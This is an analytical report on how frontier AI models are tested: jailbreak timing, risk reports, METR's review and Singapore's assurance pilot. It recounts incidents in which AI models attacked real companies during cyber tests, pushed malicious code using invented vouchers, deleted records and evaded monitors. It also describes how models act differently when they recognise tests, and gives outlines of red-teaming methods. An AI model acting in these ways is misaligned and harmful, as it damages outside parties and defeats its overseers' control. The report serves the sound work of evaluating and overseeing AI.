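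Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argued that the public therefore could not know whether the safeguards were good enough. This criticism is fair, because the jailbreak had worked on every request and the institute, having developed the attack, was unusually well placed to check the repair. Rerunning the attack on a correctly configured version would probably have taken less than a day, and testers could have tried to adapt the attack in a few more days. These delays are small compared with the several weeks for which OpenAI later held back parts of Astra's development and release.

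The possible harm was more limited than it would have been with Astra. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and the model had not produced a complete attack on well-protected software in the company's tests. But judging from its simulation, the institute thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access, and many organisations have networks like that.

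### Why developers give so little time

Outside testing is hard for developers to time, because an early checkpoint differs from the product and a late one leaves few days for testing before launch. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days, and even the later one differed slightly from the version OpenAI released. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences.

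One solution is to test both an early version, to build and adjust the tests, and a late one, for a shorter confirmation. Long relationships between developers and evaluators also save time. The four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, so they already knew its policies and grading. A firm without that experience could spend much of a three-day test learning them.

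Security is another reason for caution. Outsiders may need versions with weaker safeguards, and every extra copy or account gives a thief another chance to steal access. The tests can also cause harm. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes cyber tests in which the UK institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. Across 122 runs, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its controls.

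This is a good reason to isolate tests from the internet more carefully, but a weaker reason to give evaluators less time, because proper isolation also takes time to set up.

Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released Astra two days later. Both companies released more models on 22 September. The European guideline of at least 20 working days for most evaluations is longer than the gap between Anthropic's two launches. Evaluators could test several models at once, but they would need more staff. A company that waited for them could also lose customers to a competitor that released its model sooner.

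Developers also point out that testing continues after release. OpenAI planned to keep testing GPT-5.6 during a preview period and throughout deployment, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreak that people reported. It had already spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single GPU) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which is more computing than any outside evaluator could do in a week.

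Testing after release works reasonably well for faults that a company can repair before they do much damage, since it can update a model that runs on its own computers. It is much less useful if one successful attack could cause a disaster, or if anyone can download the model, because the developer can't recall the copies. Acting on an evaluator's bad news after release also means taking something away from paying customers, rather than delaying the release.

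### When an evaluator gets no time at all

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute for testing, though it let similar US organisations test the model, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, so the decision probably explains why Anthropic's card for them doesn't list the institute among those who tested the cyber safeguards.

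The institute previously had unusually deep access to Anthropic's work. Ticong reports that it received systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, early safeguards and data from the classifiers, and that Anthropic changed its defences in response to the institute's findings. Ticong also points out that Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5 even though it had limited that system to selected US organisations, so such a restriction doesn't explain the change.

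Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes this to *Politico*, which quoted a senior US official as saying that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute tested Astra before its release on 3 September, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless US officials had finished testing it first.

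The request was about who tests first, so the institute might still have received the models later. But if American testing fills all the time before a launch, the British testers can't influence it. CAISI can replace some of their work, since both bodies test hacking ability. Losing a second expert team still matters because different testers find different faults. METR's tests of Fable 5.1, which supported Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research, don't fill this gap because they had a different purpose.

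### How long safeguards hold

The UK institute has been measuring how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced in December 2025 that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, describes a rise of about this size, from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months for some models. The institute still broke every system it tested.

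Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so the 40-fold figure doesn't apply to safeguards in general. Developers have worked especially hard on biology, and a company could truthfully advertise the longer time even if its model could be jailbroken almost immediately on another subject. Protection also varied between companies, and models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

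Davies found that general ability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He credits the improvement in safeguards to engineering work on them. Companies can therefore improve protection by spending more on it, but they can't expect it to improve just because they release a more capable model.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 may not be comparable with the best times from 2025, though they look similar. The GPT-5.5 test covered cyber safeguards, and the longest earlier times may have been for biology. The institute warned against such comparisons for Fable 5. Attackers also improve, so a new model that withstands six hours of attacks from a team with another year of experience may have stronger safeguards than an old one that lasted seven.

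Stronger safeguards will also make short tests less informative. An expert team that needs six hours to break a model can find the weakness within a three-day test and perhaps check a repair. If the safeguards would hold for four days, the team will fail to break the model, and readers of its report won't be able to tell whether the safeguards would hold for four days or a year.

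## Testing for misalignment: Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Most of the tests described so far assume an attacker who wants something the model should not give. Developers also test for misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions even though nobody has tricked it. For example, it might claim to have finished work it hasn't done, or sabotage a task while appearing to help.

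Suppose the shoe shop tells its assistant to keep refunds under £2,000 a month. On the 28th, with £1,990 already paid out, the assistant starts telling customers they have missed the deadline for returns when they haven't. A tester who tries it on the 5th will find nothing wrong, because the fault depends on the running total. To find the fault, the tester has to guess what triggers it or simulate many ordinary months.

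Rare faults can still do a lot of harm. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks will probably not misbehave in a test of 1,000 runs, but if customers give it a million tasks a day, it will misbehave about 100 times a day.

Evaluation awareness limited what Apollo could conclude about Astra, and it is a harder problem because more runs don't solve it. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test and do damage because it acts as if nothing is at stake.

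Developers do act on such tests despite these limits. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk from misalignment as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low". The main models assessed were Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall.

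Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims, which amount to answers to these questions.

| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Do the models have strong abilities to do harm covertly? | Unlikely |
| How much harm should one expect from the misalignment Anthropic knows about? | Little |
| Do the models have a severe, unknown misalignment that affects them everywhere? | Very unlikely |
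| How much harm should one expect from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts? | Little |
| Would something prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment? | Likely |
| Would something prevent a catastrophe from unknown misalignment that affects a model everywhere? | Somewhat likely |
| Has Anthropic considered enough of the ways things could go wrong? | Yes |
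| How large is the risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned? | Low |

The shop's refund fault is context-dependent because it appears only near the monthly limit. Context-dependent misalignment is harder to find than pervasive misalignment, Anthropic's term for misalignment that affects a model everywhere.

Anthropic judges pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion only if they don't share a weakness. Evaluation awareness could be a shared weakness, because it could have made both the earlier models and the current ones look better aligned than they were.

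The evidence came from several kinds of testing and analysis. In automated behavioural audits, an AI system puts the model through many simulated situations and looks for misconduct. These audits test a wide range of situations with little effort, but evaluation awareness can distort their results more easily than it can distort the other evidence. Pilot use, in which staff give the model real work before they rely on it more widely, is more realistic but covers fewer situations. Anthropic also reviewed training data, which can reveal tasks that reward bad behaviour, and analysed the models' internal activity, which may not match what they write.

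Monitoring is meant to catch what the tests miss. Automated monitors check records of the models' work inside the company after the work is done. Other controls, including sandboxes, classifiers and code review, can stop an action before it does harm.

Anthropic acknowledged that it might have underestimated how common evaluation awareness is, how good its models are at covert action, and how harmful and hard to find context-dependent misalignment is. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists several problems in Anthropic's own practice, including grading that put pressure on the models' chain of thought and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. The grading matters because a model that learns to write reasoning that graders like may give monitors less useful information.

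### Why METR agreed, and why it was not reassured

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their reason for agreeing becomes less reassuring as models improve, and Anthropic has since released more capable ones.

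The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". The review appeared almost ten weeks after the public version of the assessment, but that gap is only a rough indication of how long they spent on it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. Its comments led to minor wording changes and better methods in METR's experiments, but did not change the conclusions.

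Outside reviewers had more information for earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR interviewed staff and received written answers. For METR's March 2026 review of the risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. SecureBio's review of chemical and biological risks, published in July, took two months. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that SecureBio's review drew on 110 pages of additional material and answers to more than 70 questions.

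Because METR had limited access, its reviewers could not check most of Anthropic's facts themselves, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Their criticisms are less affected, since they are mostly about whether the conclusion follows from the evidence Anthropic presented. The reviewers called that evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

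Anthropic used a benchmark to measure how well its models can hide what they are doing. Jurkovic and colleagues thought it a poor substitute for testing whether a model can evade the company's actual monitoring. The benchmark left out some ways of evading a monitor, such as persuading it that a harmful action is legitimate, which models had since done in real incidents.

Some of those incidents also looked like the severe, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had expected to cause little harm. This is probably the most damaging criticism, because it applies to Anthropic's reasoning as well as its estimate. If something happens after an argument was used to show it was unlikely, the argument probably has other gaps.

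The internal version also contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that the risk was higher for two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research. People who read only the public version would therefore have had too favourable a picture, even if Anthropic had good reasons for each deletion. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed.

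METR's main recommendations would add ordinary red-teaming to this work. METR wants Anthropic to attack its monitoring from end to end, by trying to get a harmful action past every layer meant to notice or block it. Testing each monitor separately could miss an attack that exploits the gaps between them. METR also wants Anthropic to consider how a model might corrupt the company's safety decisions, for example by giving misleading advice to the people who make them.

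### More access for METR

Anthropic began changing METR's access before the review appeared. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 reports that the exceptions include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what the six publish, but it can demand the removal of certain kinds of confidential information, and it decides what counts as such. METR may say what access it had.

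This should let evaluators see how training and monitoring work in practice, rather than rely on the company's description. METR had much wider access for its November report on a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research beyond human control. In that report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

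Even when METR gets wider access, the public sees less than METR does. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so that it would not help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe the gaps. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the rest, but that is still better than having to trust only Anthropic, which has a product to sell.

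### Cyber tests that reached real companies

The incidents that weakened Anthropic's argument came from cybersecurity tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic ran these exercises without the cyber safeguards that its released models have, as is usual when measuring hacking ability.

Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents, all during exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. TechSpot attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The table draws on Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

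| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository and used stolen credentials to enter a company's database | Kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target |
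| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth |

The damage from Mythos 5 could have been much worse. Fifteen outside systems installed its package, but Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new software. The repository removed the package within an hour.

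Anthropic was slow to find the incidents. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests. It reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed some records, and in August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a fourth incident that dated from January.

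Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has not missed many, although the reviewing model came from the same family as the models being checked.

### What the models made of the evidence

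In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that the real companies they attacked were simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and thought that Mythos 5 had been biased towards calling its surroundings a simulation and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

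The change followed several experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly called incoming evidence real in about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise evidence that the systems were real, but usually failed to do so during the task.

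Researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. Just before the point where the model had committed to its attack, they added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. A direct statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

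Reminders worked only briefly. When researchers told Mythos 5 which systems were in scope immediately before it acted, it stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. A developer who wants an agent to respect a limit for 30 hours can't rely on stating it once, and would do better to enforce it outside the model.

These results are more informative than those of a simulated test because they start from something the model really did. But the researchers replayed only parts of the incident, and the model may have kept misbehaving in a replay because the record already showed it doing so. Anthropic also used other models to grade many of the results. The differences between conditions are probably more reliable than any single percentage.

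Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried a cyber exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement is real. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real internet if they recognised it as real, or just as badly if they mistook it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

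The UK institute ran into the same problem after its own incident in July, when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did this far less in later tests. Anthropic suggested that better training might have helped, but the institute could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested. Evaluation awareness could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and a tester who doesn't know which cannot adjust the score to correct for it.

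### Isolation, monitoring and staff

Other developers have had similar incidents, with different errors in the set-up. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment before they reached Hugging Face's systems. In the UK institute's test, where internet access was deliberate, Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The instructions for some exercises mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in seven of ten such runs.

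Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). By the end of September the US Senate was holding a hearing on such incidents, where Chris Painter discussed patterns across the industry on behalf of METR (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

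Isolation is the most obvious remedy. After the first disclosures, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the incidents were mainly failures of containment and that the established rules of computer security still applied. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Testers should therefore check the isolation from inside the environment before each run rather than rely on a partner's assurance. They should also write down which systems are in scope and make sure the task can be solved within them.

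The rules have already become stricter. The UK institute no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Around the time of *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had hardened its environments, increased monitoring and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks for a similar purpose.

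Monitors need to catch a break-in during the test, because finding it months later does not help the victim. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, and that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. METR had criticised Anthropic's benchmark for leaving out this kind of evasion. A monitor that also checks what the model is connecting to would be harder to mislead.

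These tests also need people who can act on an alarm. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. To be able to stop a run at any hour, a company has to staff nights or let software stop it automatically and accept some false alarms. Investigating an incident takes longer. Anthropic's initial agreement with METR for an independent investigation runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

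Many finished products can't be cut off from the internet, since an agent that handles email and shopping needs a connection to be useful. After release, companies depend more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. If that continues, developers will need stronger evidence of alignment from tests, but their models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

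## Companies that deploy AI: the Singapore assurance pilot

A provider has to test its model without knowing everything that companies will build with it. The shoe shop then adds its own instructions, its returns policy, a link to its order records and permission to pay refunds, and each of these can cause failures that the provider could not have tested for. If the policy document is out of date, even an excellent model will give customers the wrong deadline for returns. If the software lets the assistant open any order, anyone who tricks the assistant can find out where the shop's customers live.

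The shop also can't work out its own failure rate from the provider's system card. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, by the AI testing company Resaro, reports that the same model could pass a test for made-up facts in one product and fail it in another, depending on the prompts and the subject matter. Microsoft has an in-house team to look for such problems in its products, but a shoe shop, or even a hospital, will probably need outside help.

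### Seventeen products and sixteen testing firms

In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot to see how such testing works in practice. The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of these organisations were in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including France, Germany and the United States. They covered ten industries, among them banking, health care and technology. Five of the companies counted as deployers were vendors that sell their products to other companies.

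Nine of the products were in full use, seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve were for staff and five for the public. The organisers published their findings on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the pilot's launch, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

The organisers did not ask to see the test results. Companies are probably more willing to volunteer a live product if its failures stay private. But without the results, the pilot is much better evidence of how companies test than of how safe their products are, and readers can't tell which methods found the most faults.

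Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, counting both the deployer's staff and the tester's, though a few took hundreds of hours. At an assumed £100 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost £5,000 to £10,000. Computing costs were small. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases because they had spent so much of the time deciding what to test and how.

A few hundred test cases will find common faults but not rare ones. In a guest article in the main report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that happens once in 10,000 prompts. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure.

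Testers red-teamed seven of the 17 products. The companies had chosen to take part in a testing programme, so this isn't an estimate of how common red-teaming is among companies in general.

### A hospital's summaries

Changi General Hospital in Singapore uses a language model to summarise reports on colonoscopies and the tissue samples taken during them. The model also follows an American guideline to recommend when the patient should return for the next examination. If it miscounts the polyps, the patient might wait too long.

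The hospital hoped to use the tool widely without having a person check every summary, so it needed a reliable automatic score. It already had a score from a popular open-source tool but wasn't sure it matched doctors' judgment. A general score for summaries may weight every fact equally, but a summary that gets the number of polyps wrong can be useless even if the rest is right.

The consulting company SoftServe tested the model's facts and its recommendations separately (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). The hospital changed its prompt so that the model listed eight key facts in a fixed format. Ordinary scripts then compared those facts with correct answers that the hospital's staff and medical specialists had prepared for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe also wrote the guideline's rules into a script and compared the model's recommendations with the correct ones. A further check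 looked for contradictions, such as a size for the largest growth in a report that found no growths.

The scores are confidential, but the published findings note that the model sometimes got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because several findings can lead to the same recommendation. The mistake did not matter for that patient, but it might matter for the next one. Without the split, a test of the final recommendation alone would have counted these cases as successes.

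SoftServe also found that asking for one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than asking for all eight at once. The only change the foundation reports is the new prompt, which made the facts easier to check. The foundation doesn't report whether the hospital later changed how the model extracts them.

The whole exercise took about 30 hours. SoftServe thought 100 reports were too few to represent the variety of real ones, and suggested checking 1,000. The scripts could handle that easily, but specialists would have to prepare ten times as many correct answers, and the hospital already found it hard to get their time.

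### An airport chatbot

The test of AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, was closer to ordinary red-teaming. AskMax answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport, and anyone can use it. Two firms tested it in different ways, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2025) case study.

PRISM Eval, from Paris, tried to make the chatbot produce six kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, misinformation and help with illegal activities. Its software sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts and revised them in response to the chatbot's answers. A language model graded each answer from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information). A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

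Guardrails AI instead simulated ordinary travellers, with about 100 conversations on each topic, and looked for unnecessary refusals, toxic language and made-up facts. Its software checked for made-up facts by splitting each answer into separate claims and searching for each one in the airport's own information. The testers noticed recurring problems and changed their priorities halfway through, which they could not have done with a fixed set of questions.

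PRISM Eval measured the average number of steps it needed to get a harmful answer from AskMax, the airport's chatbot. There is no agreed number of steps that a public chatbot should withstand, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations. Comparing AskMax with bare models helped only a little, because AskMax also has filters and a store of airport information. The plan was to test the chatbot, improve it and test it again, but the case study doesn't give any scores or list the improvements.

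PRISM Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours on this part of the work, and the chatbot's developer needed about another week to connect the two systems. PRISM Eval had designed its tool mainly to test models on their own, and the case study recommends adding more kinds of prompt injection to test complete products. Having too few of these attacks is tolerable when testing a chatbot that only answers questions, but it would be a serious problem for one that can spend money.

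### Choosing what to test

Deployers used two methods to choose which risks to test for. Some, such as the bank Standard Chartered, started with a long list of AI risks and rated how much each one mattered for their product. This is slow, but it leaves a record that a company can show its regulator. Others, including Changi Airport, started with what could most hurt their users or their reputation, which is quicker but may need more justification afterwards.

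Deployers chose inaccuracy as a risk for 15 of the 17 products, more than any other risk, while only three chose security. Leaving out security is reasonable for tools that trusted employees use and check, as most of these were, but it would be a bad choice for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

Employees can also misuse a tool. Tookitaki sells an assistant that helps bank staff investigate possible money laundering. It worried that an investigator might ask for another customer's personal details, or for tips on closing alerts automatically. Resaro wrote requests like these by hand and then generated variations (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Resaro later wrote that its testing had confirmed the product's controls were "airtight". That claim is much too strong, because its test of the chatbot had only 300 questions, some of which were legitimate.

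What counts as a harmful answer also varies from place to place. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, was worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities there. According to the AI Verify Foundation's case study (2025), whether an answer was acceptable depended on local norms and court decisions. Fourtitude wrote a first set of prompts, and the testing firm AIDX used them to create more attacks.

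### Finding realistic test data

Finding or creating suitable test data was a problem for 13 of the 17 products. Old records often need anonymising, and someone has to decide what the right answer would have been for each one. A new product may have no records.

Resaro had no real client data for Tookitaki's assistant, so it used made-up data. It tested 200 case summaries in English and 100 in Mandarin, plus another 100 for which it had added typing errors, missing values and impossible entries such as negative ages to the underlying data. The work took about 150 staff hours, including set-up and analysis, and computing cost about 290 Singapore dollars. Testing with damaged data is sensible, but the testers could only include errors they thought of, and real records may contain others.

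The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that when AIDX tested a public health chatbot, it found that artificial attacks often did not resemble what a real user would write. This is a serious problem if a company wants to know how often ordinary users get bad answers. It matters less for security, because an attacker doesn't need to write like an ordinary user.

Testers have better material to work with when a product is already in use. The main report suggests looking for cases where staff ignored or overruled the AI. Nobody has to create these cases, and they show where the product fails in practice. This requires detailed enough records, which some products don't keep.

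### Testing inside the product

The hospital's test worked because SoftServe could check the facts as well as the final recommendation. Looking at intermediate steps also helps attackers. Advai, which red-teamed an online service for checking scams and false claims, improved its attacks by using its knowledge of how work passed from one step to the next.

The AI Verify Foundation considers this kind of access necessary for AI agents. An agent's final message does not show which records it opened or what else it did along the way. In four of the 17 cases, testers complained that the product did not log its steps in enough detail. Building detailed logs into a product from the start is much easier than adding them for a test, so a company that buys an assistant should ask for them in the contract.

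### AI models as graders

Testers used language models to judge answers for at least 13 of the 17 products, and used human reviewers about as often. People cannot read tens of thousands of answers, so reviewers often checked the models' judgments instead. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its judge models' ratings matched the airport's criteria, and its staff then checked a sample by hand. After a test of an insurer's road safety chatbot, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) reported that judge models were workable but unreliable without further safeguards, such as statistical checks.

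The instructions for a judge can be ambiguous. A "faithful" answer might be one that the source documents support, or one that they don't contradict. If a shop's documents never mention cleaning kits, an assistant that falsely promises every customer a free one passes under the second definition.

AIDX graded the health chatbot's answers from 1, for full compliance with a harmful request, to 5, for a refusal that steers the user towards something safe. According to the case study, an average of 4.9 could still hide critical risks. With 700 equally weighted tests, for example, a chatbot could give the worst answer 17 times and still average 4.9. A company should therefore read the worst answers before it looks at the average.

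Ordinary code is a better grader than a language model when the check can be written as code. The hospital's scripts could check a number exactly, cost almost nothing to run, and gave the same result every time. Language models are more useful for judging tone or whether an explanation is complete.

### What followed in 2026

The pilot led to a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The latest 13 case studies include accounting agents, a hiring agent and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Changi General Hospital returned with a different product, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions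 about treatment and doses.

One participant, the Singapore Academy of Law, has announced what it decided after testing. It had tuned its legal research tool for contract law, but subscribers used it for every kind of legal question. Kwek (2026), in *Speech by the Honourable Justice Kwek Mean Luck at TechLaw Fest 2026*, said that the academy then tested the tool more widely, found that it did equally well in other areas, and opened it to all of Singapore law. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes an independent test of the tool's accuracy, its consistency and whether it would reveal its hidden instructions. Resaro does not publish scores, so outsiders cannot check how good the tool is. The case does show that users can easily take a product beyond the uses its developer has tested.

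Singapore also tried to make it easier for deployers to choose a tester. In May 2026 it announced an accreditation programme for testing firms, and in October it introduced the scheme along with a guide to testing AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation can help a deployer avoid an incompetent firm, but the deployer still has to decide how robust its product needs to be, which was the airport's problem. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, an earlier guide that grew out of the pilot, acknowledges that developers still need more benchmarks for particular uses to interpret their results.

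The guide for agents reflects how products have changed since the pilot, when only three of the 17 products used a language model to direct an agent's work. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that the guide covers the tools an agent uses, the data it opens and the decisions it makes.

### Scoping a test for the refund assistant

Tools, data and decisions are also a good starting point for the shoe shop. Suppose it plans to let its assistant read any incoming email and its attachments, look up any order with the customer's name and address, send replies, and pay refunds of up to £100 without asking staff. The shop has told the assistant to keep refunds under £2,000 a month.

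Some of these permissions are wider than the job requires. The shop can require an order number and a matching postcode before its software releases a record to the assistant. It can send refunds only to the card that paid for the shoes, so a fraudster has to buy something first. It can also have the payment system enforce the monthly limit and pass later requests to staff, so that honest customers can still get refunds if a fraudster uses up the money. These changes probably cost less than testing whether the assistant behaves well without them.

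The shop then ranks the remaining harms by how bad they would be, how often they might happen and whether it could undo them.

| Rank | Harm | Permissions involved | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger obtains customers' addresses | Read email, look up orders, send replies | Hide instructions in messages, attachments and quoted text, and try to get an invented customer's address |
| 2 | The shop refunds shoes that nobody returned | Read email, pay refunds | Have people who know refund fraud look for a reusable story, and try splitting a large refund into several small ones |
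| 3 | Honest customers don't get refunds they are due | Look up orders, send replies, pay refunds | Replay 300 anonymised past emails with agreed answers, some of them with the monthly total close to £2,000 |
| 4 | The assistant sends an offensive reply | Send replies | Try a short set of provocations in each language the shop uses |

Leaked addresses come first because the shop can't get them back. Fraud comes second because the payment system limits the loss to £2,000 a month. Wrongful refusals probably cost less. If 25 customers a month are each due £80 and the assistant refuses one in ten, customers lose about £200 a month in total. But this can continue for years, because a customer who gives up may never complain.

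The testers work on a copy of the system with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. Code can grade most of the results by searching outgoing emails for the invented addresses and checking the payment records. It should also check which orders the assistant opened, since opening the wrong one is a warning sign even if the assistant never sends the address to anyone. A person or a judge model is needed mainly to grade the wording of replies.

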